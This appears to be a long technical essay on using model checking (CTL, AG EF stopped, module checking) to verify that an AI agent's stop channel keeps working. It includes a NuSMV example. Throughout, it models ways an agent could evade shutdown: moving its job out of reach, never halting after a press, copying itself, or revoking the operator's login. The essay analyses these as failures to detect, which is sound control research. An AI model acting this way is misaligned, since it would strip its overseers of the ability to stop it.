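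Deleting steps from a system only removes paths, so any LTL formula that was true before the deletion stays true, provided every state keeps a next state. For an AI agent, the deleted step could be the off switch. If we delete the step from RUN to PENDING in the running example, every LTL formula that was true stays true, but AG EF stopped changes from true to false in the version without DETACHED.

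A modeller who has to use LTL can put the missing information into the labels. If a label such as *connected* records whether the button works, removing the button changes the labels along the path, and an LTL formula can refer to that change. But the modeller must set the label correctly in every state, whereas a CTL model checker works out from the steps whether a stop is still possible. Lamport's alternative is to write, for each particular system, a linear-time formula that is valid exactly when p is always possible in that system. He gives a method for proving the formula, but no single formula works for all systems.

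For tools without a possibility operator, Computer Things recommends checking the simpler formula EF stopped by asking the tool to prove that the agent never stops. If the tool finds a counterexample, a stop is possible. This method does not extend to AG EF stopped. It can also mislead when the model has several initial states, because a counterexample from one of them does not show that a stop is possible from the others.

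CTL, in turn, cannot express the LTL formula FG stopped, which requires that on every path the agent eventually halts and stays halted. Graf (1984) proved in *On Lamport's Comparison Between Linear and Branching Time Temporal Logic* that, for transition systems, linear-time and branching-time logic can each express something the other cannot. A specification that needs both can use CTL*, which allows A or E in front of any linear-time formula. Emerson and Halpern define CTL* in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*.

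### Lamport's objection and the disabled button

Lamport's case against possibility properties also favours AG(request → AF stopped) among the seven formulas. In his comment on his own paper, he argues that people want a cash machine that must give money to a customer who presses the right buttons. The formula likewise requires that an AI agent must eventually stop after a request. Lamport points out that merely being able to withdraw money is not enough, because even someone without an account could do so if a meteorite hit the machine. The meteorite corresponds to the crash that makes AG EF at_rest true without a stop button.

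Lamport adds that people typically use possibility properties in logics that cannot express what a system must do. That explanation does not apply to CTL, which can use AF to express what a system must eventually do. Lamport came to accept possibility properties as a test of the model only after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he calls "a very reasonable person", regularly verified them with a model checker.

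An AI agent may be able to disable its stop button, whereas a keyboard cannot prevent a key press. In the running example, the agent chooses the steps to UPDATE and DETACHED. If AG EF stopped fails, the modeller may have forgotten to let the operator press the button, which is the kind of mistake Lamport's test is meant to find. But the model may also be correct, in which case the failure shows that the agent in the real system can put itself beyond the operator's reach.

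A defender of Lamport could reply that the operator can still push a plastic button after the job has moved to another machine, even though the press has no effect. If the model counted these useless presses as requests, AG(request → AF stopped) would fail in DETACHED, as it should. This is a good way to model a physical button. But a stop control may also be a page in a web console, and an agent with administrative rights could revoke the operator's login. The operator could then make no request, so the formula would remain true. The pair of requirements above handles both cases because it also requires a request to stay possible.

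### Fairness and the unused option

In a finite system, AG EF p is true exactly when p is true infinitely often on every fair path. An infinite path is fair if every step available infinitely often along the path is also taken infinitely often. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) calls this strong fairness of transitions.

To prove one direction, suppose AG EF p is true and take any fair path. Because the system is finite, the path visits some state s infinitely often. Let n be the smallest number of steps from s to a state where p is true. If n is 0, p is true infinitely often. Otherwise, some step leads from s to a state at distance n − 1. That step is available on every visit to s, so the fair path takes it infinitely often and therefore visits that state infinitely often. Repeating the argument from that state reduces the distance to 0.

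For the other direction, suppose that AG EF p is false, so some finite path leads into a trap. Extend that path so that each time it returns to a state, it takes the next available step in rotation. This path is fair, but p is never true after the path enters the trap, so p is not true infinitely often.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner state the result for reaching p at least once on every fair path. This wording has an exception. A system that starts in a state where p is true and then enters a trap has reached p once, but AG EF p is false. Requiring p infinitely often removes the exception. If p is a permanent halt, the two wordings are equivalent.

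A similar equivalence holds for probabilities. If every step has a positive probability, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1, the transition system becomes a Markov chain. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, proves that, with probability one, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and visits every state in that group infinitely often. So p recurs with probability one exactly when every reachable group like this contains a state where p is true. This condition is equivalent to AG EF p, because p can't be reached from a group that lacks such a state, and a chain that reaches any state from which p can't be reached must end up in a group where p is never true.

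The sizes of the probabilities don't affect whether AG EF stopped is true, as long as none is zero. In the version without DETACHED, if the operator presses the button on one turn in a million, the agent still stops with probability one, although at one turn an hour the average wait for a press would be about 114 years. In the original version, if the operator presses the button on 1% of turns and the agent detaches on 0.1% of its turns in WORK, the agent stops with a probability of about 91%, but AG EF stopped is false.

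Both equivalences can fail in infinite systems. In Lamport's example with two counters, the path on which x grows forever never visits the same state twice. No step is available infinitely often, so the path counts as fair even though y never reaches 17. The equivalence for probability can fail too. Suppose that, at each step, an agent adds a copy of itself with probability 0.6 and the operator halts one copy with probability 0.4. From any state, enough halts in a row would stop every copy, so AG EF stopped is true. But the number of copies tends to grow, and Katoen shows that such a random walk may never return to zero. Starting from ten copies, the chance that the operator ever halts them all is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

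These equivalences make AG EF stopped an odd way to describe an option that humans may never use. In the running example without DETACHED, the agent can alternate between RUN and WORK forever while the operator never presses the button. That path is unfair because a press is available infinitely often but never happens. The truth of the formula therefore depends only on paths where the operator eventually presses and the agent eventually obeys. But if the agent works well, the operator may never press, and still wants to know whether a press would have worked at any moment of the run.

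*Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (van Glabbeek, 2019) gives a similar example, a device that repeatedly reads a 0 or a 1 from its surroundings and passes it on. If we assume fairness, we can prove that the device eventually passes on a 1, even though its surroundings may never supply one. A referee objected that a model in which a 1 is always possible describes a device that will not be placed in surroundings that never supply a 1. To allow for such surroundings, the model would need a state in which a 1 can no longer arrive. Van Glabbeek replied that adding this state would misdescribe the device, which is always ready to accept a 1.

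Van Glabbeek's view is better for an off switch. On the referee's view, if the operator will never press the button, the system is in a state where a press is impossible, so AG EF stopped is false even though the switch works.

A fairness assumption is just as doubtful for the agent's choices. In an example from van Glabbeek and Höfner, Bob keeps phoning Alice, and each time she may answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. All the notions of fairness they compare imply that she eventually answers, but she may not want to talk to Bob. Similarly, an agent in PENDING can halt at every step but may never do so.

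Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept fairness assumptions in exceptional cases, such as a protocol that resends lost messages over an unreliable link, because no such protocol can work if the link loses every message. It is equally reasonable to assume that a network link will eventually deliver a repeated stop command, but not that the operator will eventually press the button or that the agent will eventually obey. The formula AG EF stopped does not distinguish between these three kinds of step, so it does not show whether the operator can enforce a stop without the agent's help.

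A failure of AG EF stopped is more informative than a success, which shows only that a path to a stop always exists, possibly one that requires the agent's cooperation. When the formula fails, the system can reach a state from which nobody can stop the agent even if it cooperates.

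## Running the model checker and reading its answer

A model checker evaluates AG EF stopped from the inside out. It finds the states where *stopped* is true, then those where EF stopped is true, then those where the whole formula is true. Könighofer describes the method as labelling each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. The formula holds in the model if every initial state is labelled with the whole formula.

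### The backward search

To evaluate EF stopped, the checker works backwards from the stopped states. It labels them and puts them on a list. It then repeatedly takes a state off the list, finds every state with a step leading to it, and labels any that are unlabelled and adds them to the list. When the list is empty, the labelled states make up Can(stopped), the set of states from which a stop is possible. Each state joins the list at most once, so the checker follows each step backwards at most once.

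The same set has a definition as a fixed point, which is a set that some operation leaves unchanged. For any set of states Z, let Pre(Z) contain every state with at least one step into Z. Then EF p is true in exactly the states of the smallest set Z that satisfies

Z = {states where p is true} ∪ Pre(Z)

The checker can compute this set by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation until the set stops changing. The set has to be the smallest solution. In the running example, the set of all six states also satisfies the equation, because DETACHED has a step to itself and so belongs to Pre(Z) whenever it belongs to Z. The smallest solution leaves DETACHED out because no chain of steps leads from it to STOPPED.

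AG q is a greatest fixed point. It is true in the states of the largest set Y that satisfies

Y = {states where q is true} ∩ {states whose next states are all in Y}

This time the checker starts with every state where q is true. It deletes any state that has a step out of the set and repeats this until no such state remains. A state that leads only to itself now correctly stays in the set, because q remains true there forever.

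Evaluating each part of a formula takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of steps between them, and AG EF stopped has only three parts. Könighofer gives the total time as O(|M|·|f|), the size of the model times the length of the formula. For LTL, the time grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but this hardly matters for formulas this short. The size of the model matters much more, because 30 independent yes-or-no variables give about a billion states. Symbolic model checkers reduce this problem by storing a set of states as a logical formula instead of a list.

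### The running example by hand

The table shows how the set for EF stopped grows in the running example.

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | STOPPED | *stopped* is true there |
| 1 | PENDING | it has a step to STOPPED |
| 2 | RUN | a press leads to PENDING |
| 3 | WORK, UPDATE | each has a step to RUN |
| 4 | none | the only step into DETACHED from outside comes from WORK, and its only step out leads back to itself |

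If a state joins in round n, the shortest path from it to a halt takes n steps. This is the n in Lamport's condition Pₙ. WORK, for example, joins in round 3 because the shortest way to stop from there is to return to RUN, press and halt.

For AG, the checker starts with these five states and repeatedly deletes any state that has a step out of the remaining set. It deletes WORK first, because WORK has a step to DETACHED, then RUN, which has a step to WORK, and then UPDATE, which has a step to RUN. PENDING and STOPPED remain, since neither has a step out of the pair. AG EF stopped is false because the initial state, RUN, was deleted.

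AG EF stopped is false in RUN, even though the operator can press the button there. Being able to press it makes EF stopped true in RUN, but AG EF stopped requires EF stopped to be true in every reachable state, and the agent may reach DETACHED if the operator does not press. AG EF stopped remains true in PENDING because the agent can no longer reach DETACHED from there.

If we remove the step from WORK to DETACHED, the backward search finds the same five states, but none of them now has a step out of the set, so the deletion stage removes nothing. The formula is true in all five, including RUN. It is still false in DETACHED, but that no longer matters because the system cannot reach it.

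### Reading a failure

For many formulas, a single path is enough to prove that the formula fails. If AG(request → AF stopped) fails in the running example, the checker can print the path RUN, PENDING, PENDING, …, in which the agent receives the command and never halts. The path is infinite, but a finite beginning and a repeating loop describe it completely.

The corresponding path for AG EF stopped is RUN, WORK, DETACHED, and it proves much less. It shows that the job can move to another machine, but not that the job can never come back within the operator's reach, which is a claim about every continuation from DETACHED. Demonstrating a failure of AG EF stopped therefore requires both a path to some state and a proof that stopped is unreachable from that state. Model checkers usually print the path but not the proof.

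In the running example, the proof is a single line because the only step from DETACHED leads back to DETACHED. A realistic trap may contain millions of states in which the escaped agent keeps working, copies itself and schedules jobs. The proof is then a condition that describes the trap, such as "at least one copy is running on a machine that the stop channel does not reach". This condition is a proof because it is true at the end of the path, is never true in a stopped state, and, once true, stays true after every possible step. A person can check these three facts without trusting the original search.

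If the tool offers no such condition, the modeller can start the model in the last state of the path and check AG ¬stopped, which should hold. If it doesn't, the checker will print a path from the supposed trap to a halt, which contradicts its earlier answer.

The most useful part of the printed path is the step where it leaves Can(stopped), after which a stop is no longer possible. Here that is the step from WORK to DETACHED. The developers can either prevent the agent from moving the job or extend the stop channel to the other machine, which would appear in the model as a step from DETACHED to PENDING. Either repair makes the formula true. A larger model may contain several traps, and because a checker typically prints one path at a time, the modeller has to run it again after each repair.

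### Reading a pass

When the formula is true, the tool normally prints only "true". It doesn't show the paths to a halt, and a person may not accept all of them. The halt may come from a crash, an account the real operator doesn't have, or a state labelled *stopped* by mistake.

So a pass should come with witness paths, which are examples of how the system gets from a given state to a halt. Checkers can produce these for simpler formulas. According to PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties*, the tool generates a path when a formula of the form EF goal is true. In other tools, the modeller can start the model in the state of interest and again check the claim that the agent never stops. The counterexample is the witness path.

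In the repaired example, the witness path from UPDATE is UPDATE, RUN, PENDING, STOPPED. On this path, the agent finishes its update, the operator presses the button, and the agent halts. Two of the three steps are the agent's, which a reader could not tell from the answer "true" alone.

Nobody can read a path for each of a million states. A sensible selection would include paths from the states furthest from a halt, from at least one state in each mode of the system (working, updating, mid-transaction), and one path for each kind of final step into STOPPED. That last group is the best place to look for crashes and labelling mistakes.

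### Which tools accept the formula

Support for AG EF varies, because many tools do not allow one path formula inside another.

NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, and its successor nuXmv accept it directly. Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues (2019), in *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual*, list CTL among nuXmv's specification languages and state that it inherits all of NuSMV's functions. The whole running example fits in a few lines:

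```
MODULE main
VAR
  state : {RUN, WORK, UPDATE, PENDING, STOPPED, DETACHED};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := RUN;
  next(state) := case
    state = RUN     : {PENDING, WORK};
    state = WORK    : {RUN, UPDATE, DETACHED};
    state = UPDATE  : {UPDATE, RUN};
    state = PENDING : {STOPPED, PENDING};
    TRUE            : state;
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG (EF (state = STOPPED))
```

The formula is false in this model. Removing DETACHED from the line for WORK makes it true.

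PRISM is mainly a tool for probabilistic models, but its property language also covers CTL and allows any well-typed combination of operators, according to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*. The requirement would be written `A [ G (E [ F "stopped" ]) ]`. The manual's only examples of nesting use probabilistic operators, so it is worth trying the formula first on a small model with a known answer.

The standard version of UPPAAL, which handles models with clocks, does not accept AG EF stopped because it does not implement nested formulas, according to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*. The one exception is the leads-to query p --> q, which means AG(p → AF q). In *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA* (2024), a user got a syntax error after putting an E query inside an A query, and the reply suggested leads-to instead. For a shutdown requirement, this would replace AG EF stopped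 with AG(request → AF stopped), which does not imply the original formula.

A separate version of UPPAAL does allow nesting. It uses timed alternating-time temporal logic, a relative of CTL in which a query can include groups of players. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* explains that an empty group, written `<<>>`, means the same as A. Since EF p is ¬AG ¬p, the requirement AG EF stopped becomes `<<>> [] !(<<>> [] !stopped)`.

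SPIN takes its requirements in LTL, which cannot express AG EF stopped. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, has the same limitation. In *Existential quantifiers over behaviors for temporal properties?*, a post to the TLA+ mailing list, Helwer (2024) asked about requirements that only one run has to meet. Wayne replied with a property he could not express, `[]Reachable(Shutdown)`, which is the property at issue here.

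This limit comes from the language more than from the algorithm. As Lamport points out, a finite specification should yield the same transition system whether its author thinks in linear or branching time, so the same checking algorithm applies. A modeller who can export the graph of reachable states from a tool can run the backward search on it with a short script.

TLA+ users sometimes need a different property that TLC can check. In *Checking that a specific path is always possible to take* (2025), someone wanted an interrupt to be possible at every point, and Helwer suggested `[](ENABLED Interrupt)`, which corresponds to AG can_press.

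### Lamport's proof method

A linear-time tool can still establish AG EF stopped indirectly. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) describes the method for TLA, the logic behind TLA+. The modeller adds a fairness assumption F to the specification and proves that stopped is then true infinitely often on every run. If F is a legitimate fairness assumption, then it was always possible to reach a stopped state in the original system, without F.

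In the running example without DETACHED, F can require strong fairness for the four steps that bring the system closer to a halt: from WORK to RUN, from UPDATE to RUN, from RUN to PENDING and from PENDING to STOPPED. The agent then cannot stay in UPDATE forever, and the operator cannot forever refrain from pressing, so every run reaches STOPPED and stays there. With DETACHED restored, the run RUN, WORK, DETACHED, DETACHED, … also satisfies F, because none of the four steps is available in DETACHED. This run never reaches STOPPED, so the proof fails, as it should.

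The assumption that the operator will press the button only selects runs that use the available exits. It doesn't have to be true, because the conclusion is about what is possible without it.

What makes F legitimate is that every finite run of the system has some continuation that satisfies F. Lamport calls such a specification machine closed. Suppose a careless modeller chose "the agent eventually stops" as F. The proof would then succeed in every version of the example, including the one with DETACHED, because F would simply exclude the runs that enter the trap. But the finite run RUN, WORK, DETACHED has no continuation in which the agent stops, so this F breaks the rule. Lamport proves that combinations of weak and strong fairness for steps the system can already take never break it. (Weak fairness requires the system to take a step eventually if the step stays available without interruption.)

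Infinite systems need more than fairness. In Lamport's example with two counters, x can grow forever on a fair run. In his 1998 proof, he therefore also selects a set M of helpful steps, which move x towards 0 and, once x is 0, move y towards 17. He assumes that from some moment on the system takes only steps in M, so y must eventually reach 17. This assumption rules out no finite beginning of a run, because that moment can come arbitrarily late.

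Lamport also proves that the method is relatively complete. If p is always possible, a proof of this form exists, provided that the modeller can express and prove the facts the proof needs about individual states and steps. In general, M can be the set of all steps that reduce the distance to p. In the running example, these are the same four steps as above, and following them from any state produces a shortest witness path.

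Lamport says that finding a suitable fairness assumption may not be easy. He suggests that most people will get more from simply checking that p can become true at least once, because they are more likely to do it. This simpler check is reasonable for catching modelling mistakes, but for an off switch it is EF stopped, which is too weak.

### Stuck commands and unfinished cases

Engineers already use AG EF to find commands that nobody can switch off. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* presents 22 faults found with NuSMV in industrial instrumentation and control systems, many of them nuclear. The published versions are simplified to hide where they came from.

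One example concerns a pair of commands, ACT_A and ACT_B. If the signal SET_B arrives within five seconds of ACT_A switching on, ACT_A should switch off. But if SET_B is not active during those five seconds, ACT_A gets stuck on and ACT_B gets stuck off, both permanently. Checking AG EF ¬ACT_A, which requires that ACT_A can always eventually be off, exposes the fault. The original model had only 17 function blocks but about 1.4 million reachable states.

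Pakonen also gives a linear-time formula that exposes it. That formula refers to the five-second window and the signals involved, so an engineer has to suspect the right part of the logic to write it. To write AG EF ¬ACT_A, the engineer needs only the general view that it should always be possible to switch a command off. This is a good reason to include the formula even when more exact requirements are available.

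In a second case, a signal called DONE must not freeze, and the formula is AG EF !DONE, where the exclamation mark means "not". The model had 34 blocks and about 22 million reachable states. It failed the check because a rapid series of back-and-forth commands from the operator left the logic permanently stuck. This happened without any hostile component, so a model of an AI agent's stop channel should let the operator press, cancel and press again in quick succession, as a frightened person might.

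An AG EF formula would not catch every example in the collection. In another one, contrary ON and STOP signals are both active and then both switch off in the same processing cycle. The logic misses the change, and the function stays active when it should have switched off. If a later command can still switch it off, AG EF ¬ACTIVE is true even though the system failed to respond. Catching this kind of fault requires a formula about responses, such as AG(request → AF stopped).

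Business-process analysts check the same possibility, which they call the "option to complete". It is the first of three conditions that a workflow model must meet to be sound, as Wil van der Aalst defined the term in the 1990s. It requires that a case, such as an insurance claim, can reach its end from every reachable state. This is AG EF done, where *done* labels the end. The second condition is that nothing else is still running when the case ends, much as a complete halt of an AI agent has to include its copies and delegated jobs. The third is that every task in the model can occur in at least one run.

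These checks are fast enough for everyday use. *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models* (Fahland et al., 2009) tested 735 models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields, and found that a check takes a few milliseconds. With a stop-channel model of similar size, developers could rerun the check whenever they changed the agent's permissions.

### Passes that prove nothing

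A check can succeed because the modeller has assumed the conclusion. Suppose someone reasons that the operator can always cut the power, and adds a step to STOPPED from every state of the running example, including DETACHED. AG EF stopped is then true whatever else the agent can do. The model checker has confirmed only that the modeller added those steps, and the modeller still doesn't know whether cutting the power in one building halts a job in another.

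Less visible mistakes have the same effect. A constraint meant to simplify the model may exclude DETACHED, or a typing error may make STOPPED the initial state. In either case the tool reports "true", exactly as it does for a sound stop channel.

The remedy is to break the model's stop channel on purpose and see whether the formula fails. The table shows the results for the repaired example, in which the agent cannot move the job. The last column gives the results of the same changes when every state also has the assumed power-cut step.

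| Deliberate change | Repaired example | With the assumed power cut |
|---|---|---|
| delete the press (RUN to PENDING) | false | true |
| delete the halt (PENDING to STOPPED) | false | true |
| delete the end of the update (UPDATE to RUN) | false | true |
| restore the move to another machine (WORK to DETACHED) | false | true |
| delete the direct return to the operator's turn (WORK to RUN) | true | true |

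The last column shows an empty pass. The answer is the same whatever happens to the button, the halt or the agent, so we can't learn anything about them from it.

One change, removing the step from WORK to RUN, leaves the formula true in the repaired example too, because the agent can still return to the operator's turn by starting and finishing an update. So a check that doesn't detect a break is not always empty. The modeller has to find the remaining path and decide whether it is a real backup or an accident of the model. Here it is hardly a backup, since the operator would get a turn only after the agent had chosen to update itself.

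Counting steps is a quicker but weaker test. Lamport notes that TLC reports how many different steps of a given kind occur in the model. If it finds no presses of the shutdown button, the operator in the model can never press it. A suspiciously low count is also a warning, because it may mean that presses occur only before the agent begins work.

These precautions matter more if a language model writes the formal model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations are usually valid code, so a tool accepts them even when the meaning is wrong. Newer language models may do better, but deliberately breaking the stop channel in the formal model tests the translation whoever wrote it.

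*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) describes Antahkarana, a runtime that carries out the actions of AI agents. Every property that the checker verifies must come with deliberately broken models that the checker has to reject, a rule Soni calls the "teeth" discipline. A release must pass automated tests that include these rejections, so a bug that made the checker approve everything would block the release.

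The part of the model that covers a single governed agent has 273 reachable states, and five invariants hold in all of them. For example, the agent cannot call a tool without a token authorising that action, exceed its budget or grant itself permission to write. The checker also finds the shortest possible counterexample for each of five broken models. In the runtime's core model, which has 291 reachable states, it finds a four-step path to an action that bypasses the control layer and an eight-step path to an action that continues after a supervisor's command.

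These results are good evidence that the checker can detect the kinds of fault Soni built into the broken models. They are weaker evidence that it can detect other faults, because Soni also chose the properties and wrote the checker, and acknowledges that all the numbers come from the project's own tests.

The properties are also invariants, and they do not include AG EF stopped. The closest property is that an agent takes no action in any later time step once a supervisor's pause or kill has taken effect. A runtime in which no kill ever took effect would satisfy this. To cover shutdown, the release tests would also need AG EF stopped and broken models to test it against, such as one where the kill command never arrives and one where the agent can start a process that the supervisor does not control.

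## Finding out whose cooperation the path needs

EF stopped requires that some path leads to a halt, but the agent may choose some of the steps on that path. In the running example without DETACHED, a stop is possible from all five states, so AG EF stopped is true. But the witness path from UPDATE showed that the operator may depend on the agent to finish an update before the press and to halt after it. The formula is true even though the agent could stay in UPDATE or PENDING forever and never stop.

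A stop is enforceable from a state if the operator can make it happen no matter what the agent does. Here, a stop is enforceable only from STOPPED, where the agent has already halted. In RUN, the operator can press, but the agent can then wait in PENDING forever. In WORK and UPDATE, the operator may never get another turn.

### Computing the enforceable set

To find the states from which a stop is enforceable, the checker has to know who chooses the step out of each state. The running example's table lists this under "Whose turn", which CTL ignores. The search again works backwards from the stopped states, but it now treats the two parties differently. An operator state joins the set if at least one of its next states is already in it, because the operator can choose that step. An agent state joins only if all of its next states are in the set, because the agent may choose any of them. The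 enforceable set is the smallest set Y that satisfies

Y = {states where *stopped* is true} ∪ {operator states with at least one next state in Y} ∪ {agent states with all next states in Y}

A program can do this almost as quickly as the search for EF. For each agent state, it counts the next states that are not yet in the set. Whenever a state joins the set, the program traces back the steps that lead to it and lowers the count of each agent state it finds. An agent state joins the set when its count reaches zero.

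In the version without DETACHED, PENDING has two next states, STOPPED and PENDING itself. Its count falls from two to one when STOPPED is added to the set, but it can't reach zero, because that would require PENDING to be in the set already. No other state leads to STOPPED, so the search ends with only STOPPED in the set.

A failed check also yields a plan by which the agent can avoid a halt forever. Outside the enforceable set, every step the operator can take leads to another state outside it, and the agent always has at least one step that stays outside, so it only has to keep taking such steps. In this example, the plan is to wait in PENDING after a press, and from it the developers can see exactly which behavior the design fails to rule out.

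### Two repairs

Suppose the developers first make the halt unconditional, so that STOPPED is the only next state of PENDING. PENDING then joins the set, and so does RUN, because the operator can press there. WORK and UPDATE stay outside because the agent can start an update and never finish it. If the developers also remove the step from UPDATE to itself, every update must end, so UPDATE joins the set, followed by WORK.

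| State | Stop possible | Enforceable in the original design | Enforceable with an unconditional halt | Enforceable if updates must also end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOPPED | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PENDING | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RUN | yes | no | yes | yes |
| UPDATE | yes | no | no | yes |
| WORK | yes | no | no | yes |
| Total | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Forcing updates to end would not help without the unconditional halt, because the agent could still ignore the press even though the operator would always get another turn.

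With the unconditional halt alone, the operator can enforce a stop from the initial state, RUN, but one who doesn't press on the first turn may never get a second turn. The specification must therefore require that a stop be enforceable from every reachable state, just as it must use AG EF stopped rather than EF stopped.

If we put DETACHED back after both repairs, WORK drops out of the set again. The agent could return from WORK to RUN, but it could also move the job out of reach, and a single bad option is enough to exclude an agent state.

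In this search, the round in which a state joins is also the largest number of steps the agent can force on an operator who is trying to stop it as quickly as possible from that state. In the fully repaired design, WORK joins in round 4, although the shortest path from WORK to STOPPED has three steps, because the agent can add a step by starting an update.

Deleting a step from the model fixes the problem only if the real system changes too. Removing the wait in PENDING is justified if a program outside the agent kills the job and revokes its credentials as soon as the button is pressed. A timer outside the agent could likewise cancel and roll back an unfinished update. Perez makes a similar argument from the legal side: if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation has to rely on limits set beforehand on what the agent can do and on "external layers that do not depend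 on the agent's cooperation".

### Module checking

The general theory behind this check is module checking. In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi distinguish closed systems, whose own state completely determines their behaviour, from open systems, whose behaviour also depends on an environment. An ordinary model checker treats every system as closed, as if every choice in the model will stay available, including those the environment makes.

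Kupferman and Vardi's *Robust Satisfaction* illustrates the difference with a cash machine. The machine waits for a customer, reads whether the customer wants to deposit or withdraw, takes in or pays out the money, and goes back to waiting. Under ordinary model checking, it is always possible for the machine to eventually get money, because a path leads from every state to a deposit. But if every customer withdraws, the machine never gets any.

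Module checking accounts for such queues by pruning the tree of futures. The environment may cut off branches only at its own choice points, and it must leave at least one branch at each. An open system satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every tree that this pruning can produce. The full tree is one of them, so a system that passes module checking also passes ordinary model checking, but the converse is false.

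The environment may prune the tree differently each time the system reaches the same state. For example, an agent could finish its first hundred updates and stay in the next one forever. Even a small model can therefore have infinitely many pruned trees, so a tool cannot check them one by one.

For a shutdown requirement, the agent is the environment, and the operator and the stop channel together are the system. These roles are easy to reverse, because the AI is the system being built and the human interacts with it from outside. With the roles reversed, the check would fail even for a perfect stop channel, because it would have to allow for an operator who never presses stop, just as the cash machine check allows for customers who never deposit. The check may therefore remove the agent's choices from the tree, but it must keep the operator's option to press stop, even if the operator never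 uses it.

Kupferman and Vardi prove that module checking is much harder than model checking for CTL in general. Module checking is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. They prove the hardness by turning another hard problem, deciding whether any system could satisfy a given CTL formula, into module checking.

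The requirement AG EF stopped avoids this complexity. Kupferman and Vardi call formulas of the form AG EF p "always possibly" properties and prove that module checking them takes time linear in the size of the model. Their algorithm runs the backward search described above, then checks that every reachable state is in the resulting set. *Module checking* (2001), the longer journal version by Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, confirms that developers can easily adapt existing model-checking tools to these properties.

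Memory may still be a problem, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parallel components. For a fixed formula, ordinary CTL model checking can in principle avoid storing all those states. Kupferman and Vardi's results make it unlikely that module checking can do so, even for "always possibly" properties. This could affect a model in which one stop must reach many copies of an agent.

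After the first repair, the rule that at least one branch must remain forces the agent to move from PENDING to STOPPED, because no other branch is left. But a real program can freeze. Godefroid drops the rule in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking*, so his environment may refuse every step. Under his definition, the first repair works only if the modeller assigns the halt to the stop channel instead of the agent. His models make this easy because they assign individual steps to the system or the environment, whereas Kupferman and Vardi assign whole states. His definition is safer for a shutdown requirement because it doesn't let the modeller rely on the agent to halt itself.

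Jamroga and Murano (2014) proved in *On Module Checking and Strategies* that module checking cannot be reduced to alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of players can enforce. One reason is that the environment's choices in module checking are irrevocable. They prune the tree before the formula is evaluated, so every part of the formula refers to the same pruned tree. Another reason is that the environment may leave several options open instead of picking one. Neither difference affects AG EF stopped, for which module checking comes down to whether a stop is enforceable from every reachable state. Researchers had long assumed that module checking was a simple special case of alternating-time temporal logic. In *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, Jamroga and Murano attribute the scarcity of research on module checking after 2002 partly to the belief that it was nothing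 new.

### Using an ordinary model checker

A modeller without a module checker can get a reliable answer from a model checker such as NuSMV by avoiding claims that some path has a given property. Kupferman and Vardi prove that module checking and model checking agree on formulas that contain only claims about all paths. As with LTL formulas, removing paths cannot make such a formula false.

The earlier pair of requirements, AG(¬stopped → EF request) ∧ AG(request → AF stopped), does not qualify because its first half contains EF. With the unconditional halt but without the limit on updates, the pair is true, although the agent can stay in UPDATE forever. Replacing the first half gives a pair that covers this case:

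AG AF(can_press ∨ stopped) ∧ AG(request → AF stopped)

Here ∨ means "or". The first half requires that, on every path from every reachable state, the operator eventually gets a chance to press, unless the agent has already stopped. The second half requires that every press lead to a halt. Together they imply that a stop is enforceable from every reachable state. Of the three designs in the table, only the one with both repairs satisfies both halves.

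This pair can be too strict, because it also constrains the operator's choices. Suppose the operator has to log in before pressing and may put off logging in forever. The first half is then false, even though the operator could log in and enforce a stop at any time. The backward search avoids this problem.

### Fixing the agent's policy

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its steps. A developer who has trained a particular agent might put its policy into the model and check AG EF stopped again. The property can hold in the open model, which keeps all the agent's choices, and fail once the policy is added, or the reverse.

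In the version without DETACHED, AG EF stopped is true in the open model. If the agent's policy is never to leave PENDING, the step from PENDING to STOPPED disappears, so no path leads to a halt after a press and the formula is false.

In the original version with DETACHED, the formula is false in the open model. If the agent's policy is to return from WORK to RUN every time and to halt after every press, the system cannot reach DETACHED, and the formula is true.

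This happens because removing steps has opposite effects on AG and EF. The system can reach fewer states, so AG has fewer to cover, but fewer paths lead out of each state, so EF is harder to satisfy. Kupferman and Vardi use the term "mixed" for formulas that combine both kinds of requirement.

Module checking removes the uncertainty because each policy is one way of pruning the tree. The formula AG EF stopped holds under every policy exactly when a stop can be enforced from every reachable state.

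A check with a fixed policy is still useful because it may show that a particular agent can be stopped, even in a design that could not stop every agent. But the result no longer applies once the policy changes, which can happen through retraining, a new system prompt or an update. An enforceability result still holds after such a change, as long as the new agent cannot take any step that is missing from the model.

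Some policies also leave several options open, as when a language model picks its output partly at random. A halt in PENDING then counts as possible under AG EF stopped, however unlikely it is.

### Whether the agent should count as an adversary

A check against every possible policy includes policies that no developer would expect. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, object that treating the environment as arbitrary and possibly hostile usually makes it "too powerful" for any working design to exist. They point out that the parts of a system often cooperate in practice, especially if the same people design them. This is the case when a company trains an agent and also builds its stop channel. A check against every policy would reject any design in which the agent finishes or undoes a transaction before halting, unless something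 outside the agent limits how long that takes.

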